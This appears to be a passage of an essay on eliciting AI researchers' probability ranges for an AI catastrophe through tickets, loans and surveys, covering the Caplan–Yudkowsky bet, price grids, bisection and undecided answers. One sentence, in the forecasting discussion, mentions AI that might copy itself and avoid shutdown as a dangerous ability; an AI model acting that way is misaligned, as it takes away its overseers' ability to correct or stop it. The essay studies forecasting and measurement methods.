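Bettors can avoid the problem by betting on something that would happen while everyone is still alive. In the growth bet, for example, MacAskill stakes $10,000 of real money against Moll's $40,000, which is equivalent to paying $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the growth happens. If we ignore other motives, MacAskill's lower probability for the growth is at least 20% and Moll's upper probability is at most 20%. We can't infer MacAskill's upper probability or Moll's lower probability from the bet.

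Economic bets reveal little about the probability of catastrophe, because explosive growth could also make everyone rich. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes one such bet. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. Caplan is on the other side of the bet and also judges the outcome. Karnofsky is undecided about whether the change would be good or bad.

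Rosenberg and colleagues looked for earlier events that would be more informative. In 2023 they spent eight weeks with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Questions about near-term economic effects did not seem to be among the strong ones, so the growth bet is probably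 an even poorer guide to E.

An earlier event is more useful if E can't happen without it. AI can't kill a tenth of humanity without killing at least a million people, so a ticket on "AI kills at least a million people before 2050" is worth at least as much as a ticket on E. If a researcher sells the million-death ticket at 12, her upper probability for E is at most 12%. She can expect to settle the bet in a working economy, unless the death toll rises from a million to a tenth of humanity almost at once.

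Gambles on earlier events can put an upper bound on a researcher's probability of E but not a lower bound, so they can't show that she is worried about E. A researcher who buys the million-death ticket at 10 may still think that AI will never kill a tenth of humanity. To set a lower bound, she would have to buy a ticket on an event that guarantees E, such as AI killing everyone, and she could never collect on that.

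### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

The remaining solution is to pay the worried person in advance. She keeps the money if the catastrophe happens and repays more than she received if it doesn't. Econlib (2012), an economics website, suggested that people who expect the end of the world, or of the dollar, should take $1 today and promise the normal return plus a little extra if they are wrong.

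Five years later, Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with goals its makers did not intend ends the world before 1 January 2030.

Much of the bet's text defines what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, or if someone who wanted to end the world did so with an AI under their control. Yudkowsky wins if the world ended because someone built an AI, thinking it was a great idea, and turned it loose. If life appears to go on as normal, the world has not ended, and neither party may argue that it is a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone. A third party settles unclear cases. Yudkowsky's debt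 passes to his main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 of value from him.

The clause about humans on the surface makes the bet easy to settle, because anyone still alive can check it. It also makes Yudkowsky's event far narrower than E. Caplan would still win if AI killed half of humanity by 2029.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Caplan describes the bet as a measure of how strongly Yudkowsky believes in doom, though readers often take it that way. In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to exploit both records by betting that the world would end. He said the idea "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without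 Yudkowsky.

### The loan in numbers

Suppose a researcher receives 100 now and owes 200 in ten years if no catastrophe has occurred. Let p be her probability of a catastrophe in that time and r the yearly interest rate at which she converts money now into money later. In ten years' money, she receives 100(1+r)^10 and expects to repay 200(1−p). She gains in expectation if the first amount is larger, which means that

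$$p > 1 - \frac{100(1+r)^{10}}{200}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, 100 now is equivalent to about 163 in ten years. Dividing by 200 gives 0.81, so she gains only if p is above 19%. The bound changes a great deal with the rate, and much less if the loan is short:

| Yearly interest rate | Lowest p, if she owes 200 in ten years | Lowest p, if she owes 200 in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 44% |
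| 5% | 19% | 39% |
| 7% | 2% | 34% |

A researcher who accepts the ten-year loan may believe that a catastrophe is quite likely, or she may just be used to paying 7% for credit. Suppose B's range for a catastrophe within ten years were 2% to 20%, the same as for E. B would then refuse the loan if B's interest rate were below 4.8%, accept it if the rate were above 7.0%, and be undecided in between.

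The four-year loan resembles a bet described in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid a second taker $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of at least 19% a year, so modest differences in interest rates matter less.

A more serious problem, even with a short loan, is that the researcher may be able to borrow elsewhere. *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that the ten-year bet is equivalent to an ordinary loan at 7.18%, with all interest due at the end. A bank that charges 5% will give her about 123 today for the same promise to repay 200, and she won't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. She should therefore reject the bet and borrow from the bank, whether she puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 60%. The formula works only for someone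 who has no better source of credit.

The sceptic's side of the bet is no more informative about his probability of extinction. If Caplan had kept his $100 in savings, the end of the world would have made the savings worthless too. He therefore only needs to consider what happens if the world survives, in which case the bet is better whenever it pays more interest than his savings account. Someone who thought extinction had a 50% chance could have lent the money on the same terms for the same reason.

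Caplan argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. This may be a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but it has little force against a researcher who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. At an interest rate of 5%, her expected gain from the ten-year loan is less than 2 in today's money, and she has an 80% chance of having to repay the 200.

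### Default, abundance and distaste

The lender also faces the risk of default. *Loans are bets on doom* notes that an ordinary borrower who stops paying has usually repaid something already, whereas the lender in this gamble gets nothing until the last day of the loan. Land would be good security, but few survey respondents will mortgage their homes to take part. The chance of default also changes what can be inferred from an acceptance. If the researcher borrowing at 5% interest thinks there's a 10% chance that she won't repay even if the world survives, and she doesn't mind defaulting, the lowest p at which she gains falls from 19% to about 10%.

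Even if everyone survives and pays their debts, AI may change what money is worth. *Loans are bets on doom* counts as "doom" a future so abundant that money stops mattering, because in either case repayment is no burden to the borrower. A researcher who gives 5% to catastrophe and 15% to abundance has a 20% chance of escaping that burden, so she gains from the ten-year loan at 5% interest. Her acceptance would look like pessimism even though she mostly expects things to go well. Conversely, if she expects AI to take her job, so that repaying 200 would hurt as much as repaying 250 does now, she needs a p of about 35% before she gains.

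People may also want the money now for reasons unrelated to p. A researcher might think that 100 does more good for AI safety this year than 200 would in ten years, and accept the loan whatever their value of p. MacAskill has agreed that if he wins the growth bet, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. This addresses the suspicion that he wants the money for himself, but the money could still be more useful in some futures than in others.

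Some people don't want to bet on deaths. One reader of Caplan's post said that he probably wouldn't take Yudkowsky's side even after AI had killed its first million people, because it would be too depressing. The buyer of a ticket on E profits if people die, so a researcher who finds this distasteful will refuse to buy at prices that match her beliefs, and her lower probability will come out too low. Her upper probability is less affected, because the seller of a ticket profits if people live. Rewording the purchase as the sale of a ticket on "E does not happen" won't help, because she still profits from the deaths. Offering a separate answer for people who object to the bet would at least keep their refusals from being counted as indecision.

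### A model question for E

The hypothetical ticket seems the best choice for a survey, mainly because its faults are the easiest to accept. A loan depends too much on the respondent's finances, and an earlier event can't give a floor for E. An urn is a good alternative for respondents who dislike prices, though it needs the same supposition about money. The introduction below can be used with both versions of the question, and the price of 5 is only an example.

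> In this question, the event happens if, from today to the end of 31 December 2049, AI causes a number of deaths equal to at least a tenth of today's world population, whether all at once or over many years. This includes the case in which AI kills everyone. AI causes a death if an AI system carries out or directs the action that leads to it, or gives people a means of killing that they could not have obtained without AI. A war or an economic crisis that is merely about AI does not count. A ticket pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The price and any payoff change hands on 1 January 2050, in today's money. Suppose that a judge who knows all the facts decides whether the event has happened, that both sides pay in full, and that a cent is worth as much to you if the event happens as if it does not. These assumptions are not evidence about how likely the event is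 or how many people would survive it. Each offer is separate, and your only alternative to accepting it is to do nothing.

The buying version continues:

> Someone offers to sell you one ticket for 5 cents. If you buy it, you gain 95 cents if the event happens and lose 5 cents if it does not. What do you do?
>
> – I buy the ticket.
> – I reject the offer.
> – I am undecided.
> – I object to betting on this event.

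The selling version continues:

> Someone offers to buy one ticket from you for 5 cents. If you sell it, you lose 95 cents if the event happens and gain 5 cents if it does not. What do you do?
>
> – I sell the ticket.
> – I reject the offer.
> – I am undecided.
> – I object to betting on this event.

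## Choosing the prices and their order

The model question offers a ticket on E at a price of 5. A researcher who buys at that price has a lower probability of at least 5%, but it could be 6% or 90%. To locate her lower and upper probabilities, a survey has to make the offer at several prices.

The grid here has nine prices: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They leave ten gaps in which a bound can lie, counting the one below 0.1 and the one above 50. (No coin is worth a tenth of a cent, so a survey with this grid should raise the prize from 100 cents to 10 euros. The prices then run from 1 cent to 5 euros.)

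### Two searches instead of one

Under de Finetti's rule, one search is enough, because the price at which someone stops buying is also the price at which she starts selling. B stops buying long before B starts selling, so the survey has to search twice. The simplest way is to go through the whole grid once for buying and once for selling. Economists call such a series of offers a multiple price list. B answers the 18 questions like this:

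| Price | Offer to buy | Offer to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 | buys | rejects |
| 5, 10 | undecided | undecided |
| 20, 50 | rejects | sells |

In both searches an undecided answer counts as "no", since B hasn't agreed to the trade.

Bisection gets the same result with fewer questions by starting in the middle of the grid and halving the remaining range after each answer. B buys at 2, so the survey can skip the four lower prices. B is undecided at 10 and then at 5, the only price left between 2 and 10, so the buying search ends after three questions. The selling search also takes three questions, as B rejects the offer at 2, is undecided at 10 and sells at 20. Some respondents will need a fourth question, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight gaps. Four answers can distinguish 16, so nobody needs more than four questions per bound.

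Six questions give the same information as 18. B's lower probability is at least 2% and less than 5%, and B's upper probability is more than 10% and at most 20%. To find out whether the lower probability is nearer 2% or 5%, the survey would need another price, such as 3.

The second search could be even shorter. Someone who buys at 2 and sells at 1 loses 1 whatever happens, so after B buys at 2, the survey could skip the lowest selling prices and start at 10, which would save B one question. But this assumes that the buying answers are right, and researchers could not detect respondents whose selling answers would have contradicted them.

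A survey can also shuffle the offers. This doesn't reduce the number of questions, but it prevents people from giving the same answer down a list out of habit. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, advise against shuffling the prices completely because it makes the task much harder. They prefer to randomise only whether the list runs up or down.

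### Why the prices rise by ratios

Each price on the grid is 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so three steps multiply the price by ten. An evenly spaced grid of 10, 20, 30, up to 90 would also leave ten gaps, but only one of them would cover probabilities below 10%. In the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 0.12%. On the even grid, probabilities of 0.12% and 8% for E would both fall below the lowest price, although the second is almost 70 times the first. We would know only that B's lower bound is between 0% and 10%.

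Spacing the prices by ratios also suits the decisions that depend on the probabilities. A safety measure that halves the risk prevents ten times as many expected deaths when the risk is 1% as when it is 0.1%, but only 2% more when the risk is 51% than when it is 50%.

The grid has too few high prices, though. Someone who would buy at 60 and sell at 80 buys at every price on it and sells at none, so the survey shows only that both her bounds are at least 50%. Near 100%, the ratio that matters is between the chances that E does *not* happen, which suggests adding 80, 90 and 95. With bisection, these prices don't lengthen the longest search, because four questions are enough for up to 15 prices. Adding 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 as well would stay within that limit and separate a researcher who believes 0.06% from one who believes one in a million. On a full list, the six extra prices would add 12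 questions. Jack and colleagues recommend small steps around the values that matter most for the research question, so a survey for a government that will act only above 1% might put some of the extra prices near 1% instead.

Any grid can pull answers towards its middle. If respondents tossed a coin at every step of the bisection, half would end up above the middle price, where the bisection starts, and half below it. Their median would then be the middle price, which is 2 on the ratio grid and 50 on the even grid. Real respondents are more careful, but the more of them answer at random, the closer the survey's median gets to this price, which the designers chose. People with no settled opinion may also take the middle price as a hint about what is normal.

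In contrast, *Valuation Using Multiple Price List Formats* (Anderson, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) found that people's valuations of products were robust to possible framing effects. But shoppers have some idea of what products cost, and nobody has a market price for E in mind, so it's safer to start each bisection at a random price. A bisection that starts anywhere from 0.2 to 20 on the nine-price grid still finds each bound within four questions. If the bounds are lower for researchers who start at 0.5 than for those who start at 10, the starting price has influenced their answers.

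### What the order does to the bounds

Jack and colleagues ran an experiment in Cape Town in which 506 people chose ten times between cash and a voucher for prepaid electricity. The larger amount was always 100 rand, and the smaller one varied. For about half the participants, the voucher started as the much better deal and got steadily worse. They valued it at 8.9 rand more than the same amount of cash. The others saw the same ten choices in reverse and valued it at 2.4 rand less than cash, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Whether the voucher appeared on the left or the right of the screen made no detectable difference. People apparently tend to stay with the option that looked good at the start.

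With one threshold, this effect moves the estimate up or down, but with two it can also make B look more or less undecided than B is. Suppose the buying list runs up from 0.1 and the selling list runs down from 50, so that both begin with their most attractive offer. B may then keep buying for too long and keep selling for too long, which raises the lower bound, reduces the upper bound and makes B's range too narrow. If both lists begin with their least attractive offer, the range comes out too wide. If both run upwards, the whole range shifts upwards. A survey should therefore randomise the direction of each list independently, because otherwise its results may reflect the order of the prices rather than the respondents' beliefs.

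Holden, Tione and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation Bias in Multiple Price Lists*, compared starting points in an experiment with 906 farmers in Malawi, who each completed 20 lists about risk or about waiting for money. When farmers went row by row, starting from the top or the bottom shifted the point at which they switched from one option to the other by up to 0.4 standard deviations. With a faster method that started at a random point in the list, this bias was 0.08 standard deviations or less. The faster method also took less effort.

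AI researchers may be less susceptible than these participants. Jack and colleagues cite a study in which people with low scores on a maths test made inconsistent choices about four times as often as others. But the farmers were susceptible despite knowing a great deal about waiting for money, and someone who is good at maths can still lack a firm price for E.

Randomising the order lets Jack and colleagues remove the bias from a group's average by comparing the two orders, but they caution against calculating a value for each individual. A gamble survey depends on individual values, because the distance between B's two bounds is supposed to describe B. The survey can estimate the average width of researchers' ranges with some confidence, but B's own range may still be off by a gap because of where B's search started.

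### Careless answers

Someone who buys at 2, refuses at 5 and buys again at 10 has switched more than once, and no pair of bounds fits her answers. Jack and colleagues cite a review of 54 studies of attitudes to risk, in which 17.1% of observations contained this or a similar inconsistency. In Cape Town, 24% of participants switched repeatedly, 46% switched once and about 30% never switched.

A simple instruction may prevent much of this. In Bruner's *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists* (2007), students in Calgary chose ten times between a lottery and a guaranteed $5. Before they started, 45 of them heard a short script stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings and that a single mistake could be costly. The other 31 went straight to the written instructions. When the chance of winning varied, 2.3% of those who heard the script switched repeatedly, against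 13.3% of the others. When the prize varied, the rates were 6.7% and 25.8%. The groups were small, and the first two rates represent one student and four students. In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo also reduced repeated switching with a nudge, which Jack and colleagues describe as prompting people to review their answers.

Bruner concludes that repeated switching comes from inattention. An earlier experiment added "indifferent" as an answer, which 24.3% of participants used. Only 5.8% switched repeatedly, so its organisers inferred that repeated switchers are indifferent. Bruner replies that an instruction wouldn't change the behaviour of people who are truly indifferent. This isn't quite decisive, because someone who hardly cares can still try to be consistent when told that mistakes are costly. Both explanations are reasons to let people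 answer "undecided" in a survey about E. Otherwise, B would have to invent a yes or a no at 5 and again at 10, and some of the invented answers would look like mistakes.

Bisection never shows repeated switching, because it skips the questions that would reveal it. Suppose B buys at 2 and then, reading too quickly, also buys at 10. The survey moves up to 20, where B refuses, so the answers put B's lower bound between 10% and 20%. B's upper bound is also in that range, so B appears to have a nearly settled opinion. On a full list, B would have refused at 5, which would have exposed the mistake. If B makes a mistake in 5% of answers, the chance of at least one in six questions is about 26%.

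Repeating two questions per search is enough to reveal any single slip. After a slip, the search moves to the wrong side of that price, and every later correct answer moves it back towards the price. The price where the slip happened is therefore always one edge of the final gap. In the example, the final gap is 10 to 20, so the survey repeats the buying questions at 10 and 20, preferably after the selling questions so that B doesn't answer from memory. This time B is undecided at 10. B then gets the question at 5 and is undecided there too, which correctly puts the lower bound between 2% and 5%. When there are no slips, checking the edges of both gaps takes B from six questions to ten, still far fewer than 18. The same check would help with a full list, because the list shows no inconsistency when someone mistakenly buys at 5 and refuses from 10 onwards.

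A reversal may be a slip, or B may really waver at 10. It seems better to ask a third time, go with the majority and publish how many answers changed than to count a purchase only if B makes it both times, which would make carelessness look like the indecision the survey is trying to measure. Jack and colleagues mention an experiment on casual work that repeated each choice four times and explained each time what the participant could expect to earn, after which repeated switching almost disappeared. They add that such methods cost more and may lead people to give the answers they think the interviewer wants.

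Some surveys save time by going up the list and stopping at the first refusal. This is worse than bisection, because one mistaken refusal at a low price ends the search. If B mistakenly refuses at 0.5, the lower bound comes out between 0.2% and 0.5%, a tenth of its true value. Respondents in a hurry will also notice that refusing makes the questions stop. When Jack and colleagues applied this rule to their Cape Town data, they could no longer see the order effect they had found with the full lists.

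### Asking for the two numbers directly

A survey could ask people where they would switch instead of making a series of offers. *Explaining the BDM* describes 2,000 choices between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, and suggests saving time by asking only for the amount at which the person would switch. Conte et al. (2026) describe a similar format that shows the full list and asks for the row where the person switches, which makes repeated switching impossible. Jack and colleagues object that such a format may hide errors without reducing them.

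In the direct version for E, B names the highest price at which they would buy the ticket and the lowest at which they would sell it. There is no starting price to influence the answers and no grid to limit them. But B may be sure about buying at 2 and sure about not buying at 5 without having an exact price in between at which this changes. B would have to name one anyway, so both ends of the range would be falsely precise, as a single probability would be.

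Asking for a lower and an upper *probability* is riskier, because people can interpret these terms in several ways. B might say "0.5% to 40%", meaning that no probability outside this range is reasonable, and still be willing to pay 2 for the ticket. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that people's stated ranges roughly matched their bets on coloured chips, but no comparable test exists for catastrophes.

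Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked language models directly for the smallest probability they considered "plausible" and the largest they considered "defensible" for each possible answer to a quiz question. If the lower probabilities added up to more than 1, they asked again. They then tested whether wide ranges were a sign of wrong answers, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ranges scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on three sets of questions, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for a single stated confidence. With GPT-5, the two methods did about equally well. Yang and colleagues also wrote a betting prompt, but it asks only for buying prices and requires them to add up to exactly $1, so it produces single probabilities. They concede that they can't fully verify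 their assumption that a model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational. Their test of the ranges also requires known answers, so nobody can apply it to a range for E before 2050.

Direct questions may work best as a check after the bisection. B could state the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, or answer "I can't be more exact." If B says 3 and 15, both numbers fit the earlier answers and narrow the gaps. If B gives 30 as the lowest selling price after agreeing to sell at 20, either one of the two answers was a slip or B misunderstood a question. B can then answer the question about 20 again and explain the conflict before the survey ends.

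## What undecided answers and refusals mean

At a price of 10, B neither buys nor sells the ticket on E. A survey can record this only if its answer options allow it, and finding out why B hesitates usually requires another question.

### Three answer formats

| Format | B's answer at a price of 10 | What follows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | rejects both the offer to buy and the offer to sell | lower probability below 10%, upper probability above 10% |
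| Accept, reject or undecided | undecided about both offers | the same, and B has ruled out neither trade |
| Forced choice of side | buys or sells | probability at least 10% if B buys, at most 10% if B sells |

A form that allows only "accept" and "reject" gives the same bounds as one that adds "undecided", because both bounds depend only on which trades B accepts. But the form has to include both an offer to sell B the ticket and an offer to buy it from B. If it includes only an offer to sell at 10, B's refusal looks the same as a refusal from a colleague who gives E a 0.1% chance.

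Adding "undecided" as an answer separates hesitation from firm rejection. B rejects buying at 20 because B would much rather sell at that price, but B doesn't think buying at 10 would be a mistake. Another researcher might reject both trades at 10 because she has decided never to bet without a comfortable margin, and more thought won't change her answer. If the only answers were accept and reject, she and B would respond identically. Firm rejections also provide information, so the rules for computing bounds can take the difference into account.

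In a forced choice, B has to take one side of the ticket at each price. Suppose B tosses a coin to decide at 5 and again at 10. If B buys both times, the survey records B's probability as between 10% and 20%. If B buys at 5 and sells at 10, it records between 5% and 10%, and if B sells both times, between 2% and 5%. Selling at 5 and buying at 10 looks like carelessness. With more prices between 5 and 10, a few more tosses could put B's probability between 7% and 8%, and the survey would report a precise opinion that was produced by chance.

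The philosopher Anna Mahtani describes the same behaviour without the coin in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016). In her example, a bookmaker offers someone two bets at ten o'clock, loses the betting slips and offers the same bets again five minutes later. If the prices lie inside the person's range, she may accept both bets the first time and reject both the second, without having learned anything in between. Someone with an exact probability would change her answers like this only at a single price.

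So a forced choice can reveal indecision if the survey repeats it. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) used repeated choices, showing 308 people each of 15 menus of lotteries five times and letting them avoid or defer a choice at some expected cost. AI researchers won't answer every question five times, but they might answer the same forced choice at the start and end of a questionnaire. This won't identify everyone who is undecided because, as Mahtani notes, a person might adopt a rule such as "when in doubt, accept" and choose consistently despite having an unstable opinion.

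### Finding out why someone is undecided

B may be undecided at 10 for reasons that have little to do with the evidence about AI. This table lists possible reasons, each with a question that could help identify it.

| Reason | Follow-up question | Answer that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled belief | What is the best reason to buy at this price, and the best reason to sell? | She gives a serious reason for each and can't weigh them |
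| Little effort | A ticket pays 100 cents if a fair die lands on six. Would you buy it for 5 cents? | She is undecided again, though the ticket is worth almost 17 |
| Dislike of betting | Leaving money aside, is the event more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls out of 100? | She answers without difficulty |
| Unclear event | Is there a case in which you don't know whether the ticket would pay? | She names one, and can decide once she has a ruling on it |
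| Fear of being quoted | Would you decide if nobody could ever connect the answer with you? | Yes |

The urn question is about the same event but involves no bet, so if B can't answer it either, distaste for gambling on deaths doesn't explain B's hesitation. The die ticket is a bet that has nothing to do with AI. Someone who dislikes all gambling will reject that ticket too, probably firmly, but she should still be able to answer the urn question.

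Fear of being quoted is the hardest reason to detect by asking. A researcher at an AI company who buys at 10 commits herself to at least a 10% chance that her industry will kill a tenth of humanity. If she doesn't trust the survey to hide her name, she has no reason to trust it with her answer to the follow-up question. It's better to give a random half of the respondents a form that doesn't record who they are. If 30% are undecided at 10 on the ordinary form and 20% on the anonymous one, worry about exposure probably accounts for about a third of the undecided answers on the ordinary form, though the comparison can't show which ones.

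Follow-up questions can also change the answers they are meant to explain. If each "undecided" leads to five more questions, people in a hurry will soon stop choosing it. The survey should instead ask everyone the follow-ups once, at the end, including people who accepted or rejected every offer. This takes about two minutes and lets undecided people be compared with decided ones. If the decided people find just as many unclear cases as B does, the wording of the event probably isn't why B was undecided.

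When more than one reason applies to the same person, her range can't be divided cleanly among them. A researcher who can't weigh the arguments may also fear being quoted because she couldn't defend either side. But if someone is undecided about the die, her answers give almost no information about AI, and it would be best to report them separately instead of treating them as a very wide range.

### Undecided, skipped and never opened

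An undecided answer describes the respondent's opinion, while a blank leaves it unknown. If B had skipped both questions at 10, we would still place B's lower probability between 2% and 5%, but we would know only that the upper probability is more than 5% and at most 20%. B's actual answers put it above 10%. The blanks would make us less certain about B's upper probability without implying that B is any less certain about E.

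Some skipped answers can easily be inferred from the researcher's other answers, and the rest should stay blank. For example, a researcher who sells at 5 and skips the question about selling at 10 would surely sell at 10, which is a better price.

Confusing undecided answers with blank ones can change a survey's results substantially. Suppose 200 researchers open a survey that offers them 10 for a ticket on E. Of these, 90 sell, 50 reject the offer, 40 are undecided and 20 skip the question. Among the 180 who answered, 50% sell and 22% are undecided. If the analysts treat undecided answers as blanks and drop them, the share who sell rises to 64%. If they instead count the blanks as undecided, the undecided share rises from 22% to 30%.

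We can also calculate how wrong the 50% could be. If none of the 20 people who skipped the question would have sold, the share among the 200 is 45%, and if all of them would have, it is 55%. Doing the same for the 800 who never opened the form as well gives a range of 9% to 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the 50% depends on assuming that people who don't reply resemble those who do. AI Impacts received replies from about 14% of the people it invited in 2023, so its results depend on this assumption even more.

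The assumption is especially doubtful for indecision. A researcher who thinks the question has no sensible answer has good reason to ignore the invitation, and each one who does makes the field look more settled than it is. The invitation should therefore mention that "undecided" is a good answer. Those who told Svenska Dagbladet that too little is known to give an estimate could then take part. The organisers could also send a single question to a random sample of those who didn't reply, asking whether they would buy at 10, would sell at 10 or are undecided.

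### Experiments that let people avoid a choice

Economists have been trying for some time to find out whether people who won't choose really have no preference. People who must pick one of two options will always give an answer, so the experiment has to include a way to avoid choosing.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, recruited people for two sessions and had them choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. People could commit to a choice in the first session or wait until the second. Committing in the first session earned a small bonus, so a person who was merely indifferent had a reason not to wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete", which means that for some pairs of options people neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. Danan's *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) adds that the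 amount of indecision was stable across lotteries with different levels of risk.

This result suggests that B's range may not describe B's beliefs. Everyone knew the chances in the lotteries were 50-50, so people must have been unsure how much the risk was worth to them. B could hesitate at 10 for the same reason, even with an exact probability for E.

A researcher may also put off a bet on E for a month because she expects news in the meantime, and she would want to wait for it even if she had an exact probability today. Danan assumes that people who pay to wait are undecided and want to reflect. That's plausible for a lottery over small gains, but it may fail in a survey about AI.

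In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), students in Maastricht made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. They won €15 for drawing their own colour. Across the choices, the number of winning balls in the first urn fell from 100 to none in steps of five. The second urn had the same unknown mixture in every choice. Students could also pick a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device choose for them.

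Someone who gives the unknown urn a single probability, say 42%, should never need the middle option, and someone whose probability is exactly 40% should need it once. Of the 35 students in the analysis, 48% chose it at least twice, and more than a third at least three times. Those who used it repeatedly mostly did so in consecutive rows, which is what B's pattern would look like with urns.

Cettolin and Riedl then tested other explanations for this. If students chose the middle option because they were careless or didn't care about small differences, they should choose it just as often when the alternative to the known urn is a sure €7.50. But 90% of a new group used it at most once. Another explanation is that people treat neighbouring probabilities, such as 40% and 45%, as practically the same. The original students' choices in a separate set of 33 lotteries showed some of this tendency,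 but it was strong enough to explain the pattern for only 3 of the 17 who had used the middle option repeatedly.

A third experiment tested whether raising the prize for the unknown urn by a third, to €20, would make students undecided at higher numbers of winning balls in the known urn. For example, a student whose range for the unknown urn is 33% to 47% is undecided, with equal prizes, when the known urn has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. With the higher prize, the range of known urns she can't rank against the unknown one moves up by about a third, to between 44 and 63 balls (assuming that money is worth the same to her at both levels). She should then be undecided at 45, 50, 55 and 60. The students' indecision did move upwards, with statistically significant increases at 55 and 60 balls. They also used the middle option slightly more often, 2.6 times instead of 2.1, but that difference could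 be chance.

Students who chose the middle option may not have been undecided, because it is labelled "indifferent" and gives a random draw, which some people may like. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), claims less than the working paper. It still finds that about half the participants don't fit the standard models, but those models also assume that mixing two options with the same guaranteed payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which one a person prefers. Without that assumption, someone with complete preferences could choose the random draw repeatedly. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) attributes deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. So one half is probably too high an estimate of the share of students who were undecided. But it could instead be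 too low, since a student with no preference between the urns could have just picked one.

For a survey of AI researchers, the difference in indecision between known and unknown odds is more useful than the exact percentage. Cettolin and Riedl's students rarely used the middle option when they knew the odds and often used it when they didn't, which suggests that much of the indecision came from the missing information. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found indecision with known odds too, so some will remain whatever the event. These results give the organisers of a first gamble survey some reason to plan for a large undecided group. Students considering an urn of balls are a poor substitute for researchers considering E, but E is probably no easier to judge.

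Allowing people not to choose may also make the choices they do make more consistent. Gerasimou and Tejiščák, with colleagues, ran two experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and another could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently. If this carries over, adding "undecided" would make B's purchase at 2 and sale at 20 more reliable, because B's answers would no longer include guesses. *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice* (Feldman and Zhou, 2022) describes a preregistered design that is the closest to a gamble survey. People could defer some of the choices on a price list, and their deferrals would show the range over which each person is unsure. The lists are about lotteries, though, so they concern people's tastes and not their beliefs about an event.

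### Can it be reasonable to decline both sides?

Even if people often have no exact probability, perhaps they should. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the best-known argument for this, using two bets on an event H. Bet A, against H, loses 10 if H happens and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B, on H, wins 15 if H happens and loses 10 otherwise. Someone who takes both gains 5 for certain.

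For a person with an exact probability p, the expected gains are

$$\text{against } H:\; 15 - 25p \qquad\qquad \text{on } H:\; 25p - 10$$

The bet against H is attractive if p is below 60%, and the bet on H is attractive if p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she always takes at least one of the bets. Now suppose her range for H runs from 10% to 80%. The expected gain is then between −5 and 12.5 for the bet against H, and between −7.5 and 10 for the bet on H. She may reasonably decline either bet considered alone. But if she declines one and then the other, she ends up with nothing when she could have had 5 for certain by taking both.

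Elga assumes that she knows from the start that both offers are coming, that her opinion of H won't change between them, and that she cares only about money. He says no perfectly rational person would decline both offers under these conditions. B faces the same problem with buying at 5 and selling at 10, which together would guarantee a gain of 5.

Elga then looks for a rule that lets people have probability ranges but stops them from declining both bets. One rule is to act on the middle of the range, here 45%. But it would be strange for evidence that doesn't support an exact probability to support an exact price of 45 for a ticket. Another rule is that declining the bet against H narrows a person's range to between 60% and 80%, so that they would accept the bet on H. But then they become more confident in H without any evidence, which Elga compares to becoming confident of rain because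 you chose to wear a poncho.

Two better proposals are that she should plan for both bets and keep to the plan, or that she should judge her choices as a sequence and avoid any sequence that is sure to do worse than another. Elga rejects both because, when the bet on H arrives, the money she can win or lose from it is the same whether or not she has already declined another bet. If she cares only about money, he argues, declining it can't be reasonable in one case and irrational in the other. Since no rule works, he concludes that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for everything.

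### Which replies survive

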